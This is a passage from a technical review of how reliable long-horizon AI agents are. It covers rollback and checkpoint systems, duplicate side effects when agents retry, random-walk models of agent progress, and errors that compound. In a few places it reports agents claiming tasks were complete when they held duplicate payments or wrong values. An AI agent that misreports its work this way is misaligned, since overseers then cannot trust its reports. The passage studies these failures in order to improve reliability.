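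Another remedy is to check the work before saving it. Suppose a check takes three steps and catches every error, but the agent notices nothing between checks. An error then wastes the whole interval instead of half of it. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the task takes about 1,500 steps on average, a quarter more than with instant detection, but the agent needs to keep only one checkpoint. In practice checks miss some errors, so a cautious agent would still keep older checkpoints.

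*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent checkpoint can still be the wrong one to restore, because it may contain a document that failed validation or a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. The paper scores the choice of checkpoint separately from the result, so restoring a rejected version that the rules exclude counts as a mistake even if the agent then repairs it.

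Rollback helps because something has detected an error. Restarts at times unrelated to how the run is going do much less. *Channel Duality and Midpoint Invariance in Random Walks with Resetting* (Vega Coso, 2026) proves this for a process that moves randomly between success and failure. Such restarts leave the chance of failure unchanged if the process starts at the midpoint, and otherwise make the nearer outcome more likely.

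### What each method restores

An agent's state includes its conversation, its files, the programs it has started, its long-term memory and whatever it has changed in outside services. Most methods restore only some of these.

| Method | What it restores | What it leaves changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart in a fresh environment | Files and conversation, losing all good work | Outside services |
| Conversation rewind | The agent's context | Files, programs, long-term memory, outside services |
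| Workspace restore | Files, sometimes with the context | Running programs, outside services |
| Machine snapshot | Files and running programs | Outside services |
| Compensation | Outside changes that have a known reverse action | Traces of the original action |

Restoring only part of an agent's state can leave it inconsistent with the rest. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that cleans a database and writes a report of its changes. If only the report is reverted, it no longer matches the database. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes a similar problem in common agent frameworks, whose undo functions remove recent conversation turns but do not restore an earlier version of long-term memory.

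Restoring a state also differs from replaying the steps that led to it. *SecondChance* warns that a replay can have a different result, for example when a command depends on the network. Its tests restore each checkpoint afresh and compare recorded outputs, database values and file fingerprints before the model may act.

Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into short ones, each paired with a compensating action that reverses it. If a trip-booking saga reserves a flight and a hotel and then fails to rent a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Compensation works only where a reverse action exists, and Waghmare and Sufi classed 3% of agent tools as compensable. It isn't a true undo, because the hotel has received both a booking and a cancellation.

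Rollback is rare in work on agents that keep memory between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them. Mechanisms that undo outside effects were even rarer.

### Rewinding context and files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files at every call to the language model. One tool lets the agent list up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each. Another takes it back to a chosen point and requires it to write a note for its restored self about what went wrong. AgentRewind then reverts the files, cuts the context back to that point and inserts all the notes written so far. It reads the earlier steps from its log without running them again.

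Their main test, MettleBench, has 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. When an agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has not met. A run ends after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Agents that restarted carried notes from their earlier attempts.

| Strategy after a failed submission | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
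|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Restart from the beginning | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

The strategies had different results on one task, in which an agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The agent that continued had overwritten the malformed files by running the catalogue program in the wrong mode, and it could not recreate them exactly. The agent that restarted recovered the files on each of 26 attempts but lost its finished repairs every time. The agent that rewound to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs, ran the program in the right mode and met all ten requirements.

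To isolate the effect of rewinding, Zhuang and colleagues resumed each of 50 failed runs twice from identical copies of the failed state, once with rewinding and once without. The agent completed 15 of the 50 tasks with rewinding and 4 without it.

Tests that removed parts of the system show that the context and the files have to be restored together. When the files were not restored, success on MettleBench fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% of an agent that never rewinds. The agent's context was then from an earlier point, while its files contained later changes. When the context was not restored, success was 65.9%, about the same as never rewinding. Without the note, it was 51.2%, as the restored agent could repeat the same mistake.

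These gains are limited evidence about ordinary work for three reasons. The benchmark tells the agent about each failed submission, and agents often can't detect such failures on their own. Many of its tasks also involve operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history, which makes rewinding more valuable than usual. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not design, agents solved about four more of the 89 tasks by rewinding than by continuing, a difference that could be due to chance.

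The gain from rewinding was small on the third of tasks with the shortest runs and much larger on the rest, as the cost formulas predict. But the tasks were grouped by the length of runs in which the agent simply continued. Agents that get stuck produce long runs, so the longer groups probably contain more tasks where continuing was failing.

In a similar system, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent is told that going back is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory". That depends on the error. With checkpoints every 20 steps and a five-step delay, a rollback wastes about 15 steps, whereas the desktop agents in Duan and colleagues' data repaired half of their repairable errors within two steps. Patching takes fewer steps for those errors, and rollback takes fewer for errors that would otherwise go unrepaired for dozens of steps.

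### Undoing changes to outside services

Guo and colleagues built Planarian, a system that extends rollback to outside services. The agent works in an isolated container, and its requests to those services pass through a proxy, an intermediary program. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for running commands to finish and freezes the container. It saves the files and the memory of running programs, saving only what has changed since the last snapshot. It also records its position in the list of outside requests, then lets the container continue.

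When the agent asks to change a database, the proxy saves the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it touched, all in one transaction. A rollback stops the container and reverses changes made outside it, starting with the latest. It then restores the files and finally the running programs. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state. The proxy refuses any request it cannot reverse.

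Planarian's snapshots add so little time that the best interval between them is about one step. On nine system-administration tasks, a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for full copies of the container. Planarian does much of the saving while the agent waits for the language model to respond. If a snapshot adds about 0.01 of a step and the error rate is 1%, the Young–Daly interval is 1.4 steps, and about six for full copies. When an agent can save after every step, most of the work lost to an error comes from the delay in detecting it.

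These timings come from replays of recorded runs, so they don't show whether agents complete more tasks. Guo and colleagues tested that only in games. An agent that could go back after losing scored 15 times as high in Mario and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Rollback accounts for only part of the gain, because a version that took snapshots but never went back also scored higher than the plain agent, as pausing changed the games' timing. The prototype's outside undo covers only databases and assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

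### Holding effects back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that avoids most undoing by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. The system treats a whole task as one transaction. File changes go to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real workspace, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the changes, the waiting actions and the information they came from together, then either applies and sends everything or discards it all. In one example, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted too many files. Cordon discarded the deletions before any reached the real workspace.

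In 15 trials of five scripted failures, Cordon removed every leftover change, and the task could resume each time. Two standard commands in the version-control program Git left a median of 73 changed or extra files, and no trial could resume. Adding a command that deletes untracked files let 12 of the 15 trials resume; the other three could not because Git did not restore file permissions. An agent that relies on Git for its checkpoints can therefore end up, after a rollback, in a state it was never in before.

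Once Cordon has sent a message, it can only record that it did so for later compensation. After a crash, it does not resend anything that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

### Faults that a restore would bring back

Even a perfect restore fails if the restored state contains the cause of the error. For each of the 95 failed runs in their annotation study, Wang and colleagues recorded whether returning the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. It would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 it would not, because the agent would have resumed with the same faulty plan, task description or stopping rule. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore does not reach.

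In 13 runs, the fault occurred before the work began. In ten of these, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so any checkpoint of the team's work would have come after the mistake.

These counts are a language model's judgements, not results of restoring the runs, and they concern a plain restore. Adding a note about the failed attempt might help with a faulty plan, as the AgentRewind results suggest, but only if someone has identified the plan as the problem. Saving and restoring do not detect errors, so Wang and colleagues listed checkpointing as a control that could have both observed and reached the error in only one run.

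Faulty plans are an extreme case of a wider problem with the formulas for the expected total number of steps, which assume that every step is equally likely to succeed. Suppose a 1,000-step task contains ten hard steps that the agent gets right 10% of the time, and it gets the other 990 right 99.9% of the time. The average error rate is still about 1%. But with a checkpoint every 20 steps, the expected total is about 2,070 steps, compared with 1,213 if every step had a 1% error rate, because the agent keeps failing at the same ten steps. If it can never get one of them right, it never finishes.

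### Retries that repeat outside effects

Retrying after a rollback can also repeat actions that the rollback did not undo. With checkpoints every 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the agent carries out each step correctly about 1.1 times on average. A task with five payments at arbitrary points would therefore produce about one extra payment in every two runs. Saving a checkpoint immediately after each payment prevents this if the agent notices errors at once, but not if it makes an error before a payment and notices it afterwards.

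The same problem arises without rollback. Suppose an agent's payment request times out. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have made the payment and its confirmation got lost. Resending the request is right if it never arrived, but charges the customer twice if the payment was made.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of episodes, and the agent saw no error.

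Li proves that checking cannot solve the case of the delayed request. Suppose that in one situation the request was lost, and in another it will arrive in an hour. Until then, every check gives the same result in both. An agent that always completes the task must resend the request in the first situation, so it also resends in the second, where it sees the same evidence. The original request then arrives, and the action happens twice.

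Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds and the agent waited two minutes before checking, the request took effect exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of episodes, and it raised the average episode length to 50 minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. When every service accepted these keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%.

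*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a fault stops an agent that could otherwise do the task. It runs each task twice, once with a fault and once without. In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When the confirmation of an action was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded. Automatic retries caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

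This result and Li's 0.5% involve different kinds of retry, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the automatic method, the software resends the request up to three times, while Li's strongest models decided whether to retry and usually checked first. Li also found that adding automatic retries lowered the rate of correct single effects from 72% to 50%.

How well an agent recovers also depends on when the fault occurs. The next table shows the share of otherwise successful runs in which Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered, on four multi-part tasks.

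| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All the recoveries from a partial change came from one task, in which the agent could see that the new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another task, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file, and every retry failed because nothing removed it. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints and compensation out of the comparison because nobody can snapshot a remote payment service and their test provided no ready-made reverse actions. When they made every service recognise repeated requests, recovery from a lost confirmation rose to 97% across all twelve tasks.

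*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also found that checking before a retry greatly reduced duplicates. An agent can still avoid duplicates by luck, so *RetryBench* (2026) scores a retry as unjustified if the agent had no good reason to think it was safe, even if the retry did no harm.

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether an action happened twice. Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. Idempotency keys can also fail after a rollback, because the language model rewrites each request and may give it a different key. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, while both retries with a new key did. Li suggests that the harness should assign one fixed key to each intended action. If the agent can rewind, the harness would also have to store that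 key where a rollback does not erase it.

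## Progress as a random walk

When an agent breaks an old feature while adding a new one, it ends the step with less finished work than before. The three-state model records an error at that step but not how much finished work the agent has. A random walk tracks only the finished work. At each step, the agent moves forward one unit with probability p and back one unit otherwise. It succeeds when it reaches position N and fails if it falls to position 0.

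The agent starts at position i, the number of net setbacks it can have before the run fails. It then needs N − i units of net progress to complete the task, which is close to N when the task is long.

### The gambler's ruin formula

Mathematicians know this walk as gambler's ruin. A gambler with i dollars bets one dollar at a time and stops on reaching N dollars or going broke. Let w(i) be the chance of success from position i. Looking one step ahead gives

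w(i) = p w(i + 1) + (1 − p) w(i − 1), with w(0) = 0 and w(N) = 1.

Writing the left side as p w(i) + (1 − p) w(i) and rearranging gives

w(i + 1) − w(i) = s [w(i) − w(i − 1)], where s = (1 − p)/p.

Each unit of progress therefore adds s times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. If the first unit adds x, then w(i) = x(1 + s + … + s^(i−1)), which equals x(1 − s^i)/(1 − s). The condition w(N) = 1 fixes x, and the result is

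w(i) = (1 − s^i)/(1 − s^N).

At p = 1/2, each unit of progress adds the same amount to the chance of success, so w(i) = i/N. Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, derives the equivalent formula for the chance of ruin. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeed from i = 5.

| p | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
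| 0.51 | 55.0 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.49 | 45.0 | 18.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the probability p of a forward step is above one half, the success rate levels off at 1 − s^i as tasks get longer, where s = (1 − p)/p and i is the starting margin. It levels off because nearly all failures happen early. At p = 0.6, an agent that has reached position 50 has about one chance in 640 million of falling back to 0. A 99% success rate on tasks of any length requires a starting margin of 12 at p = 0.6 and 116 at p = 0.51.

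When the agent is equally likely to step forward or backward, doubling the target position N halves its chance of success. An agent that starts at i = 10 and needs M more units succeeds with probability 10/(10 + M). No single finite chain with fixed rates can match this power law at every task length. The random walk matches it because a longer task adds positions to the chain.

When p is below one half, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length. On long tasks, each extra unit of length multiplies it by p/(1 − p), which is 2/3 at p = 0.4. Small differences in p near one half therefore have large effects. At N = 100, an agent with p = 0.51 succeeds about 45 times as often as one with p = 0.49.

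Meyerson and colleagues had a model vote on each step of the Towers of Hanoi until one answer led by k votes, which is the same walk on a small scale. With a single wrong answer competing against the right one, the walk starts halfway between defeat at 0 and victory at 2k, so the formula becomes (1 − s^k)/(1 − s^(2k)) = 1/(1 + s^k), where p is now the accuracy of one sample. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length. With p = 0.99, each hundredfold increase in length adds about one vote to the lead. Their system used a lead of 3 for its million steps. It drew its samples from a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often went with mistakes shared across samples. One step still took 18 votes, so p was not the same everywhere, and on any step where p is below one half, voting makes a wrong answer more likely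 than a single sample would. The prompt also contained the strategy for the puzzle, so the result concerns carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

### Step budgets

Many tasks have no point of ruin, and the run ends when the agent's budget runs out. In this version of the walk, the agent starts at 0, meaning no progress, and a step back from 0 leaves it there. Feller calls such a floor a reflecting barrier.

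Let h(j) be the average number of steps needed to get from position j to j + 1. The first step succeeds with probability p. Otherwise the agent has to regain the unit it lost and then try again, so

h(j) = 1 + (1 − p)[h(j − 1) + h(j)], which gives h(j) = 1/p + s h(j − 1).

Since h(0) = 1/p, each h(j) is (1/p)(1 + s + … + s^j). When p is above one half, h(j) approaches 1/(2p − 1) as j grows, and the whole task takes about N/(2p − 1) steps. When p is one half, h(j) = 2(j + 1) and the total is N(N + 1). When p is below one half, the last few units take most of the steps, and the total grows like s^N.

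| N | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 steps | 110 steps | 800 steps |
| 20 | 90 steps | 420 steps | 49,800 steps |
| 50 | 240 steps | 2,550 steps | 9.6 billion steps |
| 100 | 490 steps | 10,100 steps | 6 × 10¹⁸ steps |

Suppose now that the budget is c steps for each unit the task requires. The agent advances 2p − 1 units per step on average, so it needs a p above (1 + 1/c)/2. For c = 5 the threshold is 0.6. The agent's distance from the required pace grows in proportion to N, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of N, so the threshold becomes sharper on longer tasks. These are approximate success rates with c = 5:

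| Task | p = 0.55 | p = 0.58 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.62 | p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, 500 steps allowed | 2% | 25% | 58% | 87% | 99% |
| 1,000 units, 5,000 steps allowed | 0% | 0.3% | 53% | 99.8% | 100% |

An agent above the threshold succeeds more often on longer tasks if its step budget grows in proportion to N. If its success rate falls with length, the cause must be something else, such as a risk of ruin, a lower p on longer tasks, or a budget that grows more slowly than N. With a fixed budget, success drops sharply over a narrow range of lengths. For 500 steps and p = 0.6, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (T50) is about 105 units, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time (T80) is about 86. The ratio of T80 to T50 is 0.82, compared with 0.32 for a constant hazard.

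### Larger setbacks and uneven steps

Real setbacks are often larger than one unit. If a setback undoes m units of progress, the agent makes progress on average only if p is above m/(m + 1), which is 2/3 for m = 2 and 5/6 for m = 5. The average gain determines whether success levels off, but the size of the setbacks affects the level it reaches. The agents in the next table all gain 0.2 units per step on average and start at i = 5.

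| Size of a setback | p | Success on very long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.600 | 87% |
| 2 units | 0.733 | 67% |
| 5 units | 0.867 | 41% |

An irreversible action sends the agent to 0 from any position, so the success rate no longer levels off as N grows. At p = 0.6 the agent takes about five steps per unit of progress, so a direct loss rate of 0.001 per step ends about 0.5% of the remaining runs for each unit. At N = 100, this lowers the success rate from 87% to a little over half.

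Feller shows that a gambler's chance of ruin depends on the size of the bets. In his example, Peter has 90 dollars, Paul has 10, and Peter wins each bet with probability 0.45. Peter goes broke 87% of the time if they bet one dollar at a time but only 21% of the time if they bet ten. Larger bets help a player at a disadvantage and hurt one with an advantage. An agent with p = 0.6 that is five setbacks from ruin succeeds on 87% of long tasks. If it could work in steps half as large with the same p, it would be ten setbacks from ruin and succeed on 98%. Smaller steps therefore help only an agent that already tends to gain ground.

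The chance of moving forward also varies along a task. *Once-Excited Random Walks on General Trees* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) includes the version of gambler's ruin in which p depends on the position. The derivation is the same, except that each unit has its own ratio s, so the powers of s become products. The chance of success is the sum of the first i terms of 1 + s₁ + s₁s₂ + … divided by the sum of the first N terms.

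Suppose an agent has p = 0.6 everywhere except at one hard position, where p = 0.1. With i = 5 and N = 20, its probability of success is 33% if the hard position is the fifth, where the agent starts, and 72% if it is the tenth, compared with 87% if there is no hard position. The hard position reduces success less when it comes later because the agent can then fall back more steps before it fails.

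### Restarts

Vega Coso proved that random restarts make a walk more likely to reach the nearer end first, so they seldom help a walk with ruin. An agent that starts at 5 with a goal at 20 is nearer to ruin, so restarts lower its chance of success even at p = 0.6. If it restarts every ten steps, it can never gain the 15 units it needs and will eventually fail. In the walk with a floor, starting again from zero can only lose progress.

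If the agent notices every setback immediately and returns to a saved copy of its best state, it keeps all its progress. Each unit then takes 1/p steps on average, so the agent can make steady progress even when p is below one half. At p = 0.4 and N = 20, the task takes an average of 50 steps instead of 49,800, not counting the overhead of saving checkpoints.

A restart may still help a real agent. In the walk, two runs at the same position have the same prospects, but a real run with a confused plan may be worse off than a fresh one that has finished less.

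### Progress and correctness

The three-state model tracks whether the work is correct, and the walk tracks how much of it is done. The two models give different curves because finished work protects the agent only in the walk. In the three-state model, an agent that is clean at step 1,000 is as likely to lose the task soon afterwards as one that is clean at step 10. In the walk, an agent at position 1,000 is much farther from ruin than one at position 10.

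A small change to the walk removes this protection. Suppose the agent fails whenever it falls i units behind its best position so far, however far it has come. Its chance of reaching a new best position before that happens is (1 − s^i)/(1 − s^(i+1)), and the chance of doing so N times is

[(1 − s^i)/(1 − s^(i+1))]^N.

Success now falls exponentially for every p below 1. With i = 1, the formula reduces to p^N, the multiplication rule. At p = 0.6, T50 is 14 units with i = 5, 118 with i = 10 and about 6,900 with i = 20. Success therefore levels off in the original walk because the margin grows with progress. Margins probably do not grow this way in practice, since a deleted database can end a task that is 90% finished as easily as one that is 10% finished.

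The walk also assumes that an agent's visible position matches its true position. If an agent builds on a wrong figure for thirty steps, its visible position keeps rising until somebody finds the error, then falls sharply. Its true position stopped rising when it made the mistake. A model of both progress and correctness would need to record the position and whether the work so far contains an error.

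### What agents' positions look like in practice

Few studies measure forward and backward moves in agent runs, and those that do define position in different ways. For programming tasks, the obvious measure of position is the number of tests the code passes. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, ran five models on 100 contest problems in each of four programming languages. They re-ran the tests on every version of the program an agent wrote and recorded whether each change made failing tests pass, made passing tests fail, did both or did neither.

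Their results look little like a random walk that moves one unit at a time. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, and correcting one line can make it pass them all. When Gemma, one of the smaller models, wrote in the language OCaml, 92% of its failing versions had compile-time errors. It also made 1,196 successive revisions that made no progress, and 31% of these returned to a program it had already tried. It typically got unstuck by identifying the error in the OCaml code, after which the same algorithm passed at once.

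Steps that change nothing do not affect the gambler's ruin formula, because s depends only on the ratio of backward to forward moves, but they use up the step budget. An agent that moves forward on 6% of steps, back on 4% and stays put on the rest has the same s as an agent with p = 0.6, but takes ten times as many steps on average.

The walk also stops at N, but agents do not always stop there. Gemma made 205 rewrites of Python programs that already passed every test. In one run it rewrote a correct program because the program might be too slow, and the faster version failed every test. Gemma fixed the failures, but a later change made some tests fail again, and it submitted a broken program.

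*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure. It compares the agent's code changes with fixes known to work and calculates how much of the nearest fix is still missing, from 1 at the start to 0 when the agent has reproduced it. It then splits this distance into the smallest value so far and any increase since then, which it calls backtracking. The data cover about 154,000 runs by 38 models.

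Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047 and Claude's at 0.014. In a walk that steps forward with probability p above one half, the average distance behind the best position settles at s/(1 − s) units, where s = (1 − p)/p. If a fix consisted of ten equal units, the peaks would imply a p of about 0.76 for Gemini and 0.89 for Claude.

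That conversion is only illustrative, since both models wrote the whole fix in a single edit in most runs (77% for Gemini and 70% for Claude). The average therefore combines many runs that never moved back with a smaller number that did. The measure also depends on the text of known fixes, so an agent with a correct but unusual solution may appear far from finished. Some backward moves are useful. In one run, Gemini deliberately undid a change, found a second bug as a result, and then solved the task.

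On larger tasks, features that worked can stop working. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on web applications that they must keep extending as new requests arrive. When earlier tests were re-run at a later request, 5.2% of those that had passed no longer passed fully, and 21.0% of those that had failed now passed fully. If every test moved between passing and failing at these two rates, about 80% would pass in the long run (0.21/(0.21 + 0.052)), however many features the agent added. The number of working features would keep rising, but a large application would almost never have all its features working at once. The number of features lost would also grow with the number already built, which a random walk with constant p does not allow.

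*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) also labels each version of a program by the tests it newly passes or breaks, but it compares every version with the original code, so its labels do not record moves from one version to the next.

A more general definition of position, which needs no tests or subgoals, is the chance of success from the current state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates this chance by restarting agents from successive points in a run and counting how often they succeed. The 47 failed runs it analyses were 40 to 100 steps long, on tasks the agent solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return came a median of six steps later, but in a quarter of the runs it came at least 30 steps later.

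A random walk can produce both patterns, the quick loss through one large setback and the slow loss through a series of small ones. But the method fits curves that can only fall, so it can't show how often a run recovers lost progress. The sample also includes only failed runs, and estimating p would require successful ones too.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes the agent's search as partly a random walk, but finds that a step off the usual path makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. In a random walk with a constant p, a step back does not affect the direction of the next step.

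## Errors that make further errors more likely

The three-state model gives an agent the same chance q of making an error at every clean step, whatever happened earlier in the run. But an agent reads its own history before it acts, and it works on files and databases that it has already changed. An uncorrected error in either place can cause errors at later steps. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent that messaged the wrong coworker kept waiting for a reply. If errors often cause other errors, a model with fixed rates will underestimate how quickly a run can fail.

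### Wrong answers in the history

Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy in their running-total task fell as runs got longer, either because the context had grown or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

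When the invented history was free of errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this drop self-conditioning. Because they set the error rate themselves, task difficulty cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped a model that answered without this reasoning.

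Reasoning protects a model less when the wrong text is about the problem it is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 fairly hard problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
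|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The drops for the two strongest models are small enough to be partly due to chance, but the smallest model lost more than half its accuracy. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared as trees, the new solutions resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written from scratch did.

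In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely rejected a false claim in their own reasoning but often rejected the identical text when it appeared as a message from a user or a tool. Presenting the claim as a message led models to point out the error more often but did not make their final answers more accurate, because models often work out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

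### Errors left in the workspace

Deleting wrong text from the history works in the running-total task because nothing else is wrong. An agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated errors in the history from errors in the environment. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test in which agents fill slots in a grid, such as the venues in a weekly plan. They took 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history but not the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They then measured the share of the next few unfinished slots that ended up correct.

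| History given to the agent | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note that names the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the right answer but led to the worst results, probably because it marked the slot as finished. The note may be unrealistically helpful because it gave the correct value, which a monitor seldom knows. In a separate test, a note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

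The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much one error harms other work. The error did most of its damage in its own slot and had a smaller effect on the others. Of the 15 points that the helpful note added over the empty one, about 12 came from the slot it named. Accuracy on the other slots rose by about 6 points, though some of that rise may come from saved steps, since most runs used up their budget of 24.

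Agents often leave such errors behind even when researchers don't introduce them. In the 1,350 original runs, agents declared themselves done 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

A short memory reduces self-conditioning, but it can also lower the repair rate. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which introduced the CUA-Recovery test, reports that an error is harder to diagnose once the screenshot showing its cause has dropped out of the context. The agent must then work out the cause from its effects.

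### Drift from the usual path

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that wrong steps cluster in ordinary logs. Clusters alone do not show that one error causes another, because hard tasks also produce them. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) tried to remove the effect of difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task.

The logs come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in real software, which 22 models each attempted three times. In 515 of the 2,286 model–task pairs with three runs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A call to any other tool was off-path.

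Successful runs stayed closer to the usual path than failed runs of the same pair. The gap averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no tools in common) to 1 (the same tools). It was indistinguishable from zero over the first half of a run, barely detectable at three quarters, and clear only at the end. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, an off-path call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path; the baseline was 18.1%.

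A two-state chain with fixed rates also produces that increase, so the increase alone does not show that errors run away. After an off-path call, the next call is off-path about 41% of the time and back on the path 59% of the time, so an off-path stretch lasts about 1.7 calls. In such a chain, the extra risk falls from 22.7 percentage points after one call to 5.2 after two and 1.2 after three. Errors run away only if the risk keeps growing with the number of earlier errors, which Lee did not measure.

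The evidence that drift causes failure is also weak. The runs of a pair differ because of sampling randomness, but that randomness may first cause a mistake that tool names don't reveal, such as a misread file, and the agent may then try unusual tools because it is stuck. Runs that have already failed don't use the tools that belong at the end of a task, such as the one that writes the result, which lowers their overlap with the usual path. An agent can also make ten off-path calls in a row without any error, for example by reading ten files with an uncommon tool.

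Two of Lee's other results fit poorly with compounding errors. Runs that left the path earlier had more time to drift but were no more likely to fail. The gap between successful and failed runs was also larger on short tasks than on long ones. Lee suggests that long tasks offer more chances to recover, which is plausible but implies that drift is often reversible.

Lee's example of drift looks more like a single wrong choice. On a task to create a GitHub milestone, the successful run took six calls. The failed run made the same first five calls, chose a different tool for the sixth, and then made 32 more off-path calls without writing the required file.

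Lee also estimates that restarting the one-third of runs with the lowest overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from a regression, not from actual restarts. It assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and that this closeness causes success. A plain restart is another attempt, and attempts in the mixed pairs succeeded 49% of the time on average. If the low-overlap runs came from typical pairs, restarting them would add about 4 or 5 points. To test whether closeness causes success, Lee proposes copying a drifting run, leaving one copy alone and steering the other back to the usual path.

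### A model with several open errors

The earlier chains can be extended to let errors cause further errors. Suppose an agent has k open errors. At each step it makes a new one with probability 0.03 + 0.05k, repairs one with probability 0.25 if any are open, and otherwise keeps the same number. With no open errors, the agent makes an error on 3% of steps, as before, and each open error adds 5 percentage points. The 5 points are illustrative, since no experiment described here measures that number for agents.

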